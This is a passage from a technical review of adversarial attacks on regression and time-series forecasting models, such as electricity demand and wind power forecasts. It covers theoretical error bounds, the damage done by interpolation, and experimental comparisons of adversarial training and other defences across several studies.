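| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The first hundredfold increase in data cuts the total by 82% and the second by 45%. No amount of data brings it below 0.01.

Even a forecaster who knows f\* exactly can be wrong when an attacker alters the input. In the demand example, true demand is 110 MW at 30 degrees and rises by 4 MW per degree. If an attacker can shift the reading by up to 2 degrees, a reading of 30 may come from any temperature between 28 and 32, so true demand may be anything from 102 to 118 MW. The safest forecast is the midpoint, 110 MW, which can still be wrong by 8 MW. Peng and Yang (2025) prove this in general in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*. They measure the worst error over all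 inputs instead of the average, and find that its lowest possible value is half the largest variation of f\* within the attacker's reach. More data would not reduce this error, because it would only help a forecaster learn f\*.

The attack term is larger for rougher functions. At ε = 0.1, it is of order 0.1 when β = 0.5, compared with 0.01 when β = 1. Smoothness beyond β = 1 does not reduce it further, because even a very smooth function can have a slope. If f\* has a jump, such as a price that doubles at a threshold, the worst error is at least half the jump for any ε above zero.

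Small attacks do not change the convergence rate. For β = 1, the attack term exceeds the learning term above a radius of about n^(−1/(2+d)), which is 0.1 for 10,000 points in two dimensions. This critical radius shrinks as n grows, so smaller attacks are enough to dominate the error of more accurate models.

The rate is the same even if the attacker can shift the input in only one direction, so someone who tampers with a single temperature sensor can do as much damage, up to a constant factor, as someone who tampers with every input. This holds for the hardest function, which may depend heavily on that sensor. The direction of the attack does matter if f\* is smoother in some inputs than in others.

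### Accuracy at every input

A developer can reach this limit without adversarial training. In Peng and Yang's proposed method, the developer first estimates f\* in the ordinary way. For each new input, the developer then finds the highest and lowest estimates within the attacker's reach and returns their midpoint. The worst error under attack is at most the largest error of the ordinary estimate plus the unavoidable half-variation of f\*.

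The midpoint matters most where the true function bends. Suppose that demand is lowest at 18 degrees, when people neither heat nor cool their homes, and rises by 4 MW per degree on either side. At a reading of 18, true demand may be up to 8 MW above the minimum, so the safest forecast is the midpoint, 4 MW above the minimum. But not using the midpoint would at most double the attack's part of the error, because the attacker can exploit no more than the full variation of f\*. An ordinary model that is accurate at every input is therefore already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

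A model can be badly wrong at many isolated points and still have a low average error on clean inputs, because test inputs almost never land exactly on those points. An attacker, however, can move an input onto one. Peng and Yang give the extreme example of a model that is wrong at about e^n evenly spaced points. Its clean error can be as low as any method's, but a perturbation of size e^(−n) is enough to ruin its predictions.

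Their own method for limiting the average squared error divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial around the centre of each. The smoothing width is the larger of ε and the width that would be best without an attack, so a stronger attack calls for more smoothing once ε exceeds that width. Setting the width this way requires knowing both β and ε. A second version sets the width from the data and requires neither, but its error can be larger by up to a logarithmic factor.

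### Fitting the noise

Interpolation creates isolated errors of this kind. These errors can be harmless without an attacker. Some interpolating methods even reach the best possible rate for clean error, because they fit the noise only very close to each training point and give a sensible estimate everywhere else.

Suppose demand on a 30-degree day would normally have been 110 MW, but a factory closure cut it to 95 MW. An interpolating model trained on that day forecasts 95 MW at exactly 30 degrees. On a later 29.8-degree day, with the factory open, an attacker who raises the reading by 0.2 degrees can lower the forecast from about 109 MW to 95 MW.

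*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, a January 2026 paper by the same two researchers, calculates the cost. If a model misses no training target by more than η, the lower bound on its adversarial risk gains a third term:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\eta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

Here X_i is a training input, ξ_i is the noise in its target, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. For an exact fit, η is zero, and the term is the average, over all inputs x, of the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach.

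More data puts more training points within reach, which gives the attacker more noise values to choose from. With Gaussian noise, the expected value of the largest squared noise equals the noise variance for one point within reach, about 3.8 times the variance for 10 points and 7.7 times for 100. While most inputs have no training points within reach, the extra term is of order nε^d, so doubling the data doubles it. Once points are plentiful, it grows with the logarithm of nε^d. It has no upper limit, so the guarantee for an interpolating model eventually becomes worse than that for a model that always predicts zero.

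Interpolation also makes much smaller attacks effective. With β = 1, one input dimension and 1,000 data points, an attack starts to dominate the error of the best method at a radius of about 0.1. The corresponding radius for the best interpolating method is about 0.00001, again ignoring constants.

This can happen even when a model doesn't fit the data exactly. Among 10,000 targets with Gaussian noise, the largest noise value is usually about four standard deviations, so the true function misses at least one target by that much. A model that misses none by more than one standard deviation must have fitted some of the noise, and its risk grows with n and ε in the same way as for an exact fit. The extra term is negligible only if η is at least a large enough multiple of √(log n).

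The paper's simulations agree with the theory. With 80 training points and one input ranging from −2 to 2, an interpolating method had a median squared error of 0.093 without an attack, compared with 0.072 for a method that smooths over the noise. An attack with ε = 0.05 raised these errors to 0.827 and 0.158. In another simulation, with ε = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 points lowered the smoothing method's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating method's from 1.233 to 2.246.

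The neural network in the earlier Auto MPG experiment had no adversarial training. In each of 100 random splits of the 392 cars, the researchers trained it on 300 and tested it on the other 92. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median clean error rose from 0.595 after 30 epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.681 after 1,000, a 14% increase. The median attacked error, at ε = 0.1 on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, rose from 1.313 to 3.042.

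The median clean error was lowest at epoch 30 and the median attacked error at epoch 20. Stopping when clean error was lowest would have been slightly late for robustness, but it would have avoided the large rise that followed. Early stopping takes little effort, so developers should try it before anything more elaborate. The experiment can't show that interpolation alone caused the rise, because long training also changes a network in other ways, such as by increasing its weights.

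The rise was smaller when the network used all the inputs, which fits the theory, because training points lie further apart in more dimensions. With 10,000 evenly spread points and an ℓ∞ attack of ε = 0.1, a typical input has about 400 training points within reach in two dimensions, but an average of only 0.03 in eight. Having hundreds of inputs may not protect a demand forecaster, though. Its inputs are strongly correlated, and one mild week in May looks much like another, so its training points are probably much closer together than this calculation suggests.

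The extra term applies to any model that fits its training targets closely, however it was trained. Adversarial training avoids the term only by preventing such a close fit, and a small training radius may not prevent it. For example, linear models with more coefficients than data points still fit the data exactly when the radius is below the threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues calculated.

### Too many parameters

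Too many parameters can also harm adversarial training when the model does not interpolate. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) studied this in random-features regression in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. The model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second. The developer can therefore choose the number of parameters N independently of the number of inputs d, which is impossible in an ordinary linear model.

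They assumed Gaussian inputs, a linear true relationship with a coefficient vector of length 1, and an ℓ2 attack with the same radius in training and testing. They derived the exact adversarial risk, measured against observed values, in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 data points matched the formula closely.

Without an attack, the error peaked at N = n and then fell, and it was lowest with infinitely many parameters. Under attack, adding parameters eventually increased the error. With three data points per input and no noise, the error for ε up to 0.5 was lowest at a finite number of parameters above n and rose beyond it. With a noise variance of 0.5, the same happened for ε up to 0.05. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 data points per input, the error rose with N over the whole range.

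At ε = 1 and above, the adversarially trained models did worse than always predicting zero, whatever their number of parameters. This is partly because the attack is very strong. With a noise variance of 0.5, the formula for linear models implies that even the best linear model barely beats predicting zero at ε = 1, and cannot beat it above about ε = 1.02. But a random-features model can also predict zero, by setting all its second-layer weights to zero. Adversarial training on a finite sample did not find this better solution, presumably because the models still fitted peculiarities of the sample.

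Other researchers have proved the apparently opposite result that a two-layer network that fits its training data exactly needs many parameters to be smooth, because its steepest slope is at least of order √(nd/N). Hassani and Javanmard point out that this is a reason to prefer large models only if an exact fit is the goal. A smaller model that misses some training targets can also be smooth.

Their results concern adversarial training itself, whereas the 2026 bound concerns interpolation. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* notes that the adversarially trained models in the 2022 analysis do not interpolate, so the two harms are distinct. The assumptions of a linear true relationship and a random first layer are unrealistic, and a fully trained network may behave differently. A developer who uses adversarial training should still compare the error of several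 model sizes under attack, because the size with the lowest error on clean data may be too large.

### A bias that more data does not cure

The attack term in the minimax rate limits what a model can achieve under attack. On unaltered inputs, a good method's error against f\* should still approach zero as the data grow, but adversarial training can prevent this. *Sup-norm convergence of deep neural network estimator for nonparametric regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) proves that in some cases this error stays above a fixed positive amount with probability at least one half, for any sample of three or more points and any network architecture. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not that every application has the problem.

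In the linear example with ε = 0.5, adversarial training converges to 0.73 times the true coefficients, even with unlimited data. This bias adds 0.073 to the clean error. It arises because training pairs altered inputs with their original targets, and more data only repeats this mismatch at more points.

Imaizumi's correction changes the target along with the input. The developer first makes a preliminary estimate Ŷ of the true function, for example by averaging the targets of the nearest training points. The network then minimises

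$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x'-X_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\hat Y(x')-f_\theta(x')\big)^2$$

If the attack moves the temperature from 30 to 32 degrees, the target moves from about 110 to about 118 MW. The network no longer has to produce the same output for different inputs, so fitting the targets does not require a flatter response.

The corrected method guarantees that the network's largest error at any input approaches zero as the data grow, even if the training radius stays fixed. With a suitable preliminary estimate and network size, the square of this error falls at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any method can achieve. Ordinary least-squares training of deep networks had no such guarantee, because a network can fit well on average and still have narrow spikes between the training points. The inner maximum covers a whole neighbourhood of each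 training point, so a spike there raises the training loss.

Under attack, the corrected network's error is at most its largest clean error plus the variation of f\* within the attacker's reach, which matches Peng and Yang's minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. The network still responds fully to a falsified temperature, but no method can avoid an error of that order on the hardest functions.

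The preliminary estimate must itself be accurate at every input, so the developer needs a method that already solves much of the problem. The error bound also contains the factor ε^(−d), and the part that comes from the preliminary estimate is multiplied by ε^(−d) again. At ε = 0.1 in five dimensions, the factor is 100,000 overall and 10 billion for that part, so the bound is of little use for samples of ordinary size. The theory also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent may not do.

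In September 2025, Peng and Yang still listed as open the separate question of whether ordinary adversarial training reaches the minimax rate under attack. Imaizumi's counterexample does not resolve it, because with a fixed radius every method has an error under attack that never disappears, and a bias of similar size would not change the order of the total error.

### Perturbing features instead of inputs

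Theories of adversarial training usually assume that the developer can find the worst perturbation, which is rarely possible for a neural network. Kernel regression allows an exact solution to a related problem. A kernel method converts each input x into a long, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x) and fits a linear model to them, f(x) = φ(x)·θ. The developer doesn't need to write out the features, because the calculations use only the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), which measures how similar two inputs are.

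If the attacker perturbs φ(x) by a vector of length up to ρ, instead of perturbing x, the formula from linear regression applies unchanged. The worst-case loss is

$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\rho\|\theta\|_2\big)^2$$

As with linear models, this loss is convex and the developer doesn't have to search for the worst perturbation.

For some kernels, protecting against feature perturbations also protects against input perturbations. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)), where the length s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, moving the input by ε moves the features by at most ε/s. If s is 10 degrees and the attacker can shift a temperature by 2 degrees, ρ = 0.2 is enough. The loss above is then at least as large as the true worst-case loss at every data point, so reducing it lowers the limit on the loss an attacker can cause.

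The ceiling may be far above the actual damage, because most perturbations of the features do not correspond to any real input. Training with this loss then flattens the model more than the real attack justifies. The loss also keeps the old target, so with noisy data and a fixed ρ the model stays biased no matter how large the sample is. Reducing ρ as the data grow can remove the bias, but the ceiling then holds only for smaller and smaller attacks.

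## Experiments on tables, images and simulators

Nobody knows the true function or the noise level behind real tabular data such as house prices or wine scores. Researchers therefore attack trained models and record the mean squared error (MSE) or its square root (RMSE), which has the same units as the target.

### A penalty instead of an attack

In 2018, Nguyen and Raff ran an early experiment of this kind on six tasks from public data sets. The targets were house prices in Boston, murders in US communities, the position of CT scan slices along the body, the risk score of software files, and the wear of a ship's compressor and turbine. They trained small networks with one hidden layer and attacked them with FGSM and ten-step PGD, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on normalised inputs.

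Their defence draws 100 random points around each training input and compares the model's outputs at those points with its output at the input. If the output changes by more than their estimate of the true change, which they take to be the gap between neighbouring targets, the loss includes a penalty on the whole change, not only the excess.

They did not compare this penalty with adversarial training. The closest method they tested was gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. It approximates the min-max objective for small ε without computing any altered inputs. The table gives the MSE on clean data and under PGD.

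| Task | No defence: clean / PGD | Gradient regularisation: clean / PGD | Stability penalty: clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 / 48.9 | 13.2 / 37.3 | 14.8 / 25.0 |
| Murders | 1,840 / 2,010 | 1,760 / 1,910 | 252 / 287 |
| CT slices | 94 / 522 | 102 / 376 | 145 / 321 |
| Software risk | 0.067 / 0.322 | 0.072 / 0.157 | 0.062 / 0.251 |
| Compressor wear | 0.0003 / 0.0173 | 0.0004 / 0.0142 | 0.0003 / 0.0118 |
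| Turbine wear | 0.0001 / 0.0132 | 0.0002 / 0.0133 | 0.0002 / 0.0127 |

The stability penalty gave the lowest error under attack on five of the six tasks, but the benefit varied. On house prices, it roughly halved the error under attack without raising the clean error. On CT slices, it cut the error under attack by 39% but raised the clean error by 54%. On turbine wear, the gain was much smaller than the variation between training runs.

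The sevenfold improvement on murders came mostly from lower error on clean data rather than from protection against the attack. The clean error fell by almost 1,600, while the error added by the attack fell from 170 to 35. Murder counts run from 0 to about 1,000, so a few large cities can dominate a squared error. Switching to a loss that gives outliers less weight, with no other defence, reduced the clean error to 295.

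Gradient regularisation performed best on software risk, but only with a penalty 29 times as strong as the attack radius implies. Nguyen and Raff tuned each defence to minimise the error under PGD, the same attack they used to test it. When they combined the stability penalty, gradient regularisation and the outlier-resistant loss, the attack added only 0.013 to the error on software risk. But the clean error almost tripled, to 0.181, so the combined model was robust mainly because its predictions hardly changed with its inputs.

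### Wine scores and building energy

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested adversarial training on Bayesian neural networks, using the Wine and Energy data sets. These networks learn a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each, so they can assign probabilities to possible outcomes. Wine pairs chemical measurements with tasters' quality scores, and Energy pairs building designs with the energy needed to heat or cool the buildings.

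They compared five defences:

- Conventional adversarial training used batches that were half clean data and half inputs altered by a one-step attack.
- MIX trained on a random mixture of noisy inputs and one-step attacks with three different aims.
- NN50 used a second neural network that learned to generate harmful perturbations. Half of its training data were clean.
- The two purification methods, onPure and offPure, left training unchanged. For each new input, they estimated which training inputs an attacker could have altered to produce it, and averaged the model's predictions for those. OnPure also used the new input to update the distribution over the weights.

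All attacks had an ℓ2 radius of 2. PGD used 50 steps to increase the error. PGD+ used 25 steps to increase the error and 25 to increase the model's uncertainty. The table shows the RMSE.

| Defence | Wine: clean | Wine: PGD | Wine: PGD+ | Energy: clean | Energy: PGD | Energy: PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Conventional | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
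| MIX | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| NN50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |
| onPure | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| offPure | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 2.85 | 2.98 | 3.18 |

On Wine, the worst attack raised NN50's error only from 0.79 to 0.96, while the undefended network's error rose from 0.75 to more than 15. The tasters' scores run from 0 to 10, so an error of 15 means that the attacked network predicted impossible scores. Limiting its output to that range would have prevented much of the increase without any special training.

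A better comparison is a model that always predicts the average score. Its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the scores, which is between 0.8 and 0.9 points, or 1 if the scores are standardised. NN50 under attack was therefore about as accurate as a model that an attacker cannot influence. Both purification methods had higher errors than this baseline even on clean data, so their stability on Wine is not useful.

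The radius probably explains this. Arce and colleagues do not state how they scaled the inputs, which determines how strong an attack with ε = 2 is. Wine has 11 chemical measurements. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can move all of them by 0.6 standard deviations at once. If each runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can move four of them from one end of their range to the other. Either would be a very strong attack, and in the linear theory the best defence against such attacks is to nearly ignore the inputs.

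The results on Energy are more convincing, although the improvement looks smaller. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 10, close to the undefended network's error under attack. With MIX, the error was 2.93 under PGD and 4.69 under PGD+, so the network still made good use of the inputs, and its clean error hardly changed.

On a third data set, California house prices, the undefended network's RMSE rose from 0.20 to 0.43 under PGD. NN50 reduced this only to 0.41 and raised the clean error to 0.33. It helped more against PGD+, reducing the error from 0.76 to 0.46. MIX did worse than no defence under PGD, with an error of 0.52. The twentyfold reduction on Wine is therefore not typical, even within the same study.

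Conventional adversarial training performed poorly throughout. On California, its error under attack was 1.69, about four times that of the undefended network. Training on attacked data should not normally increase the damage from attacks, so this baseline may have been unstable or badly tuned. NN50's lead over it is therefore weak evidence that a learned attacker is better in general.

PGD+ also raised the error of the undefended networks much more than PGD did, even though half its steps had a different objective. If both attacks used the same radius, 50-step PGD fell well short of the worst-case error, and stronger attacks might raise the other errors too.

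### Calibration under attack

RMSE does not account for the probabilities that a Bayesian network attaches to its predictions, so Arce and colleagues also report the negative log-likelihood. This score is high when a model assigns little probability to what actually happened, and highest when the model is confident and wrong. On Wine, PGD+ raised it from 1.16 to 317 for the undefended network, from 1.15 to 31 for the network given conventional adversarial training, and only from 1.22 to 1.40 for NN50.

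On clean Energy data, MIX and NN50 had slightly lower RMSEs than the undefended network but worse log-likelihood scores, at 1.50 and 1.75 compared with 0.64 (lower is better). Their predicted probabilities were therefore less reliable, which matters to a user who needs a safety margin around each prediction. OffPure had a far worse score of 30.5, although its RMSE was only moderately higher.

### Simulators that can supply the right answer

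All these tests altered the input but kept the original target. This can rank models in the wrong order if the altered input describes a real change. If the temperature in the demand example really rises to 32 degrees, a perfect model has an error of 8 MW against the old target, while a model that always predicts 110 MW has an error of zero. Recomputing the target reverses the two errors, so a defence can no longer score well by ignoring the input.

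This requires a way to find the right answer for an input that nobody has measured. *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Li, 2022) had one because it studied surrogates, which are fast neural networks that imitate a slow physical simulator. The simulator calculates how a clamped plate bends under a load. The input is a 64 × 64 grid of the material's stiffness, and the output is either the displacement or the stress across the plate.

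Each network was trained on 1,024 simulated plates and tested on 1,000 others. In adversarial training, the loss weighted clean inputs at 0.8 and attacked inputs at 0.2, with ε = 0.1. Altered plates kept their original targets during training, because running the simulator for each one would have taken too long, but the test used recomputed targets.

The attacks were FGSM and a variant called FGNM, which moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Both take steps of the same Euclidean length, but FGNM concentrates its step on the inputs that most affect the loss. The table gives each network's MSE under attacks computed from its own gradients.

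| Output | Training | Clean | FGSM | FGNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Ordinary | 112 | 1,013 | 1,806 |
| Displacement | Adversarial | 110 | 127 | 115 |
| Stress | Ordinary | 856 | 4,373 | 7,813 |
| Stress | Adversarial | 729 | 855 | 803 |

Adversarial training removed nearly all the extra error and also lowered the clean error, by 2% for displacement and 15% for stress. The defended networks still responded to perturbations. Zhang and Li measured how far the outputs moved after a perturbation and found that the defended networks resembled the simulator much more closely than the undefended networks, whose movements barely overlapped with the simulator's.

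Random testing would have missed the weakness. Zhang and Li tried 100 random perturbations on each of 50 plates, all of the same length as the attack. At ε = 0.1 and above, the average error under attack, on a logarithmic scale, exceeded the largest error from any random perturbation. This matters even without an attacker, because engineers often check surrogates with random inputs.

Both attacks take a single step, so PGD might find larger errors. The defended networks were trained against FGNM and did worse under FGSM, which suggests that some of the protection was specific to the training attack. Recomputed targets are also correct only when the input has really changed, not when someone has falsified it.

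### Regression from images

In *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a different defence, the information bottleneck, on two image tasks: estimating a person's age from a photograph and the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. The bottleneck limits how much a network's internal layers retain about the input, so that they keep mainly what helps to predict the target. This is meant to leave an attacker fewer irrelevant details to exploit.

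Yu and colleagues' version had a clean RMSE of about 8.7 years on the age task. FGSM with a radius of 1/255, which is one brightness level per pixel in an ordinary image, raised it to 10.8 years, and five-step PGD raised it to 12.1. On the digits, the error rose from about 4 degrees to 5.0 under FGSM and 6.5 under PGD. Their advantage on the age task was modest, since the five competing bottleneck methods had errors of 12.7 to 13.2 years under PGD. Yu and colleagues did not attack an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, so their results do not establish how much protection any bottleneck gives.

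The PGD results also look suspicious. PGD's stated radius was 0.3, 76 times the FGSM radius if both use the same pixel scale, yet the attack added only about 1.2 years to the error. When a much larger radius barely strengthens an attack, that is a common sign of gradient masking. These networks add random noise to their internal layers, which can make gradients unreliable, so a proper test would average the gradient over many noise samples.

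The same method gave weaker results on tables. On Beijing air pollution data, its RMSE rose from below 0.03 on clean data to 0.32 under PGD with a radius of 0.3. It beat the other bottlenecks in most of these tests, but on California house prices under PGD its error was 0.76, while one of the others had 0.73.

### Trees, survival models and provable limits

Many people who work with tables use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the temperature is above 25 degrees, and returns a fixed number for each combination of results. Its output is flat between the thresholds, so FGSM and PGD fail against it as they do against rounded temperatures. However, an attacker can still push a reading of 24.9 over the 25-degree threshold.

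XGBoost, a popular method, adds up the predictions of many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks*, Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) derived a formula for an upper limit on the loss under attack. The formula is quick enough to use for every choice of threshold, so the trees can avoid thresholds that an attacker could easily exploit. On 19 data sets with a radius of 0.05, their models were up to 113% more robust than ordinary XGBoost and up to 44% more robust than the best earlier method. These figures are best cases on the researchers' own measures of robustness and do not translate into a fall in error, but they show that adversarial training can help models without usable gradients.

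Neural networks allow a similar approach. If the temperature lies between 28 and 32 degrees, a developer can calculate the range of values that each neuron in the first layer can take, then the range for the next layer, and so on to the output. The network's output must lie within the final range for any attack that keeps the temperature within those limits. But this range is often wider than the range of outputs the network can produce. If two neurons both copy the temperature and the output subtracts one from the other, the answer is always zero, but this calculation allows anything from −4 to 4. Versions that track how the neurons depend on the input give a narrower range.

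In *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization*, Potter, Maxenti and Everett (2023) used such limits to train models that predict how long a patient will survive. Their training loss weighted the clean loss and the upper limit on the attacked loss equally. They compared this method with five others on ten medical data sets, ranking all six from 1 (best) to 6. The table shows the average ranks of four of them by negative log-likelihood. The attack is FGSM with a radius of half a standard deviation.

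| Training | Clean | FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| FGSM | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| PGD | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Upper limit on the loss | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Training with FGSM or PGD improved the models' rank under attack but worsened it on clean data, while training on the upper limit improved both. Ranks show only the order of the methods, so the differences in error may be small. Potter and colleagues also ranked the models by a calculated worst case. Training on the upper limit did even better there, but this test favours it because both use the same kind of limit.

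Randomised smoothing gives a provable limit for any model, including one that is too large for layer-by-layer calculations. The developer adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. A small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't move the average far. If the outputs lie between a and b and the noise has standard deviation s in every input, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε moves the average by at most

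$$(b-a)\big(2\Phi(\varepsilon/2s)-1\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For wine scores between 0 and 10 and s = 1, the limit is 0.4 points at ε = 0.1, but 6.8 points at ε = 2, which is too wide to be useful. More noise lowers the limit but blurs the inputs, so the smoothed model may be less accurate. Arce and colleagues prove that smoothing is a special case of their purification method for classifiers, and they blame the same blurring for purification's loss of accuracy on clean images.

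### When clean error fell and when it rose

Adversarial training reduced clean error most clearly in the stress surrogate, by 15%. That network had only 1,024 training examples, each with 4,096 inputs, and attacked data made up a fifth of its loss. The result fits the linear theory, in which adversarial training acts as regularisation and helps when data are scarce. The much larger fall on the murder data came from a different penalty, probably through its effect on outliers.

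Clean error rose most on large datasets. On California, with about 20,000 records and eight inputs, clean RMSE rose by 15% with MIX, 55% with conventional adversarial training and 65% with NN50. The radius was also large, so this comparison can't separate its effect from that of dataset size. On the CT data, with 53,500 records and 384 inputs, the stability penalty raised clean error by 54%. On Wine and Energy, training on attacked data changed clean error by no more than the reported variation.

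The share of clean data in training also affects accuracy on clean inputs. Arce and colleagues varied only this share in a test on handwritten digits. A network trained only on one-step attacks classified 84% of clean images correctly, compared with 96% for one trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. With the learned attacker, the figures were 59% and 96%. These networks are classifiers, but a regression developer can easily run the same comparison.

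Adversarial training does not always lower clean error when data are scarce. Seven of the ten survival data sets have fewer than 3,000 patients, and the smallest has 146, yet training with FGSM or PGD worsened the average clean rank. Only the method that trained on the upper limit improved it.

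## Experiments on electricity, wind and other time series

A forecasting model receives new readings every hour, which gives an attacker many chances to tamper with them. But the readings follow regular patterns, so the model's owner may notice. Researchers have tested adversarial training of forecasting models on wind power, electricity use, phone calls and several other series.

### Wind power for a farm and for a country

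In 2023, Heinrich and colleagues tested two kinds of neural network that forecast wind power for the next eight hours. The first was a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. They trained one for each of ten Australian wind farms, to forecast the farm's output from its output over the past 12 hours and the predicted wind speeds for the next eight. The second was a convolutional network, a type designed for images. It forecast wind power for all of Germany from maps of predicted wind speed, each with 100 × 85 cells.

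The attacker could alter only the wind speeds, by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit so that a real change in wind of that size would never alter a common German turbine's output by more than 10% of capacity. They attacked with 100-step PGD, after checking that doubling the steps did not make the attack more successful. In adversarial training, they altered every training input with the same attack. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity. For the noise column, they tried 100 random perturbations of each input and kept the most harmful one.

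| Network | Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (farms) | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Recurrent (farms) | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| Convolutional (Germany) | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Convolutional (Germany) | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

PGD raised the undefended convolutional network's error by 41 points, so it must have moved the forecasts by at least that much on average. A real change in wind of the same size would have moved the power output by at most about 10 points. Most of the added error therefore came from the network's exaggerated response to small changes in its inputs. Adversarial training can remove this kind of error without making a model ignore its inputs. Here it cut the error under attack by 83% but raised the error on clean data by 19%.

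Adversarial training barely helped the recurrent network, lowering its error under attack by 0.31 points but raising its clean error by 0.34 points. If only the average error matters, the defended version is better only when attacks affect more than about half of all forecasts. For the convolutional network, that threshold is about 2.5%. An operator might accept the higher clean error even if attacks are rarer than that, because one forecast that is wrong by nearly half the country's wind capacity can do more harm than many small errors.

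### A robustness score from 0 to 1

Heinrich and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, towards four curves (rising, falling, constant and zigzag), and semi-targeted attacks, which pushed the forecast into one of four ranges from low to very high output. To judge the results, they combined two scores. The performance score compares the RMSE with and without the attack:

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\Big(1,\ \exp\Big(1-\frac{\text{attacked RMSE}}{\text{clean RMSE}}\Big)\Big)$$

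It is 1 if the attack does no damage, 0.37 if it doubles the error and 0.14 if it triples it. The deformation score measures how far the attacker got. If D₀ is the distance between the original forecast and the attacker's target, and D₁ is the distance after the attack, then

$$\mathrm{DRS}=\min\Big(1,\ \exp\Big(1-\frac{D_0}{D_1}\Big)\Big)$$

An attack that halves the distance to its target gives 0.37. When the attacker aims for a range instead of a curve, the distance is measured to the nearest edge of the range, and is zero inside it. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

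$$\mathrm{TARS}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{PRS}\cdot\mathrm{DRS}}{\mathrm{PRS}+\mathrm{DRS}}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the TARS is only 0.18.

With ordinary training, the convolutional network scored between 0.00 and 0.10 across the eight attacks. Adversarial training raised this to between 0.46 and 0.79. The recurrent network already scored between 0.78 and 0.90 with ordinary training, and adversarial training raised this slightly, to between 0.82 and 0.93. Although training used only untargeted attacks, the protection carried over to attackers with other aims. The convolutional network's protection was weakest, at 0.46, when the attacker pushed the forecast into the range from 25% to 50% of capacity. Some targeted attacks on individual forecasts still succeeded.

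The TARS has two weaknesses. A model that always returns the same forecast gets a perfect 1, so the TARS is meaningless without the clean error. The performance score is also higher for models that were less accurate to begin with, given the same increase in error. If an attack adds 2.4 points to the RMSE, the performance score is 0.83 for a model with a clean error of 12.9 and 0.63 for one with a clean error of 5.24.

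### Architecture or number of inputs

The recurrent network may have resisted attack better than the convolutional one because of its inputs rather than its architecture. The attacker could alter only eight wind speeds in the recurrent network's farm forecasts. The convolutional network used maps for five hours to forecast each hour, so the attacker could alter about 42,500 values. Goodfellow and colleagues showed for linear models that many tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction can add up to a large one, and Heinrich and colleagues also suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The recurrent network also received 12 readings of recent output that the attacker could not alter, which probably limited how far the attack could shift its forecasts. Only a test of both architectures on the same inputs could show whether recurrent networks are safer than convolutional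 ones.

When Heinrich and colleagues increased the attack radius for one wind farm forecast, the forecast came close to the attacker's curve only once the attacker could change the wind speeds by up to three standard deviations. The altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the false power forecast. In effect, the attacker had to invent weather that would justify the forecast. A model could resist such an attack only by ignoring the wind speeds, so adversarial training has little to offer there.

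They suggest forecasting a region's wind power by scaling up robust forecasts for several individual wind farms. This would avoid the large weather maps, but it may be less accurate. They did not test the idea.

### Attacks through related series

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked a network that forecasts ten series at once, such as the electricity use of ten customers. Because the network learns how the series move together, an attacker may be able to change the forecast for one customer by falsifying only other customers' readings.

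The attacker wants to distort the forecast for customer 1 but may alter only a limited number of the other nine series. Finding the best combination of series is hard, so the attack instead runs PGD on all the series, keeps the changes to those that PGD altered most, and discards the rest. A second version learns a probability of altering each series, then picks series at random using those probabilities, which makes the pattern harder to spot.

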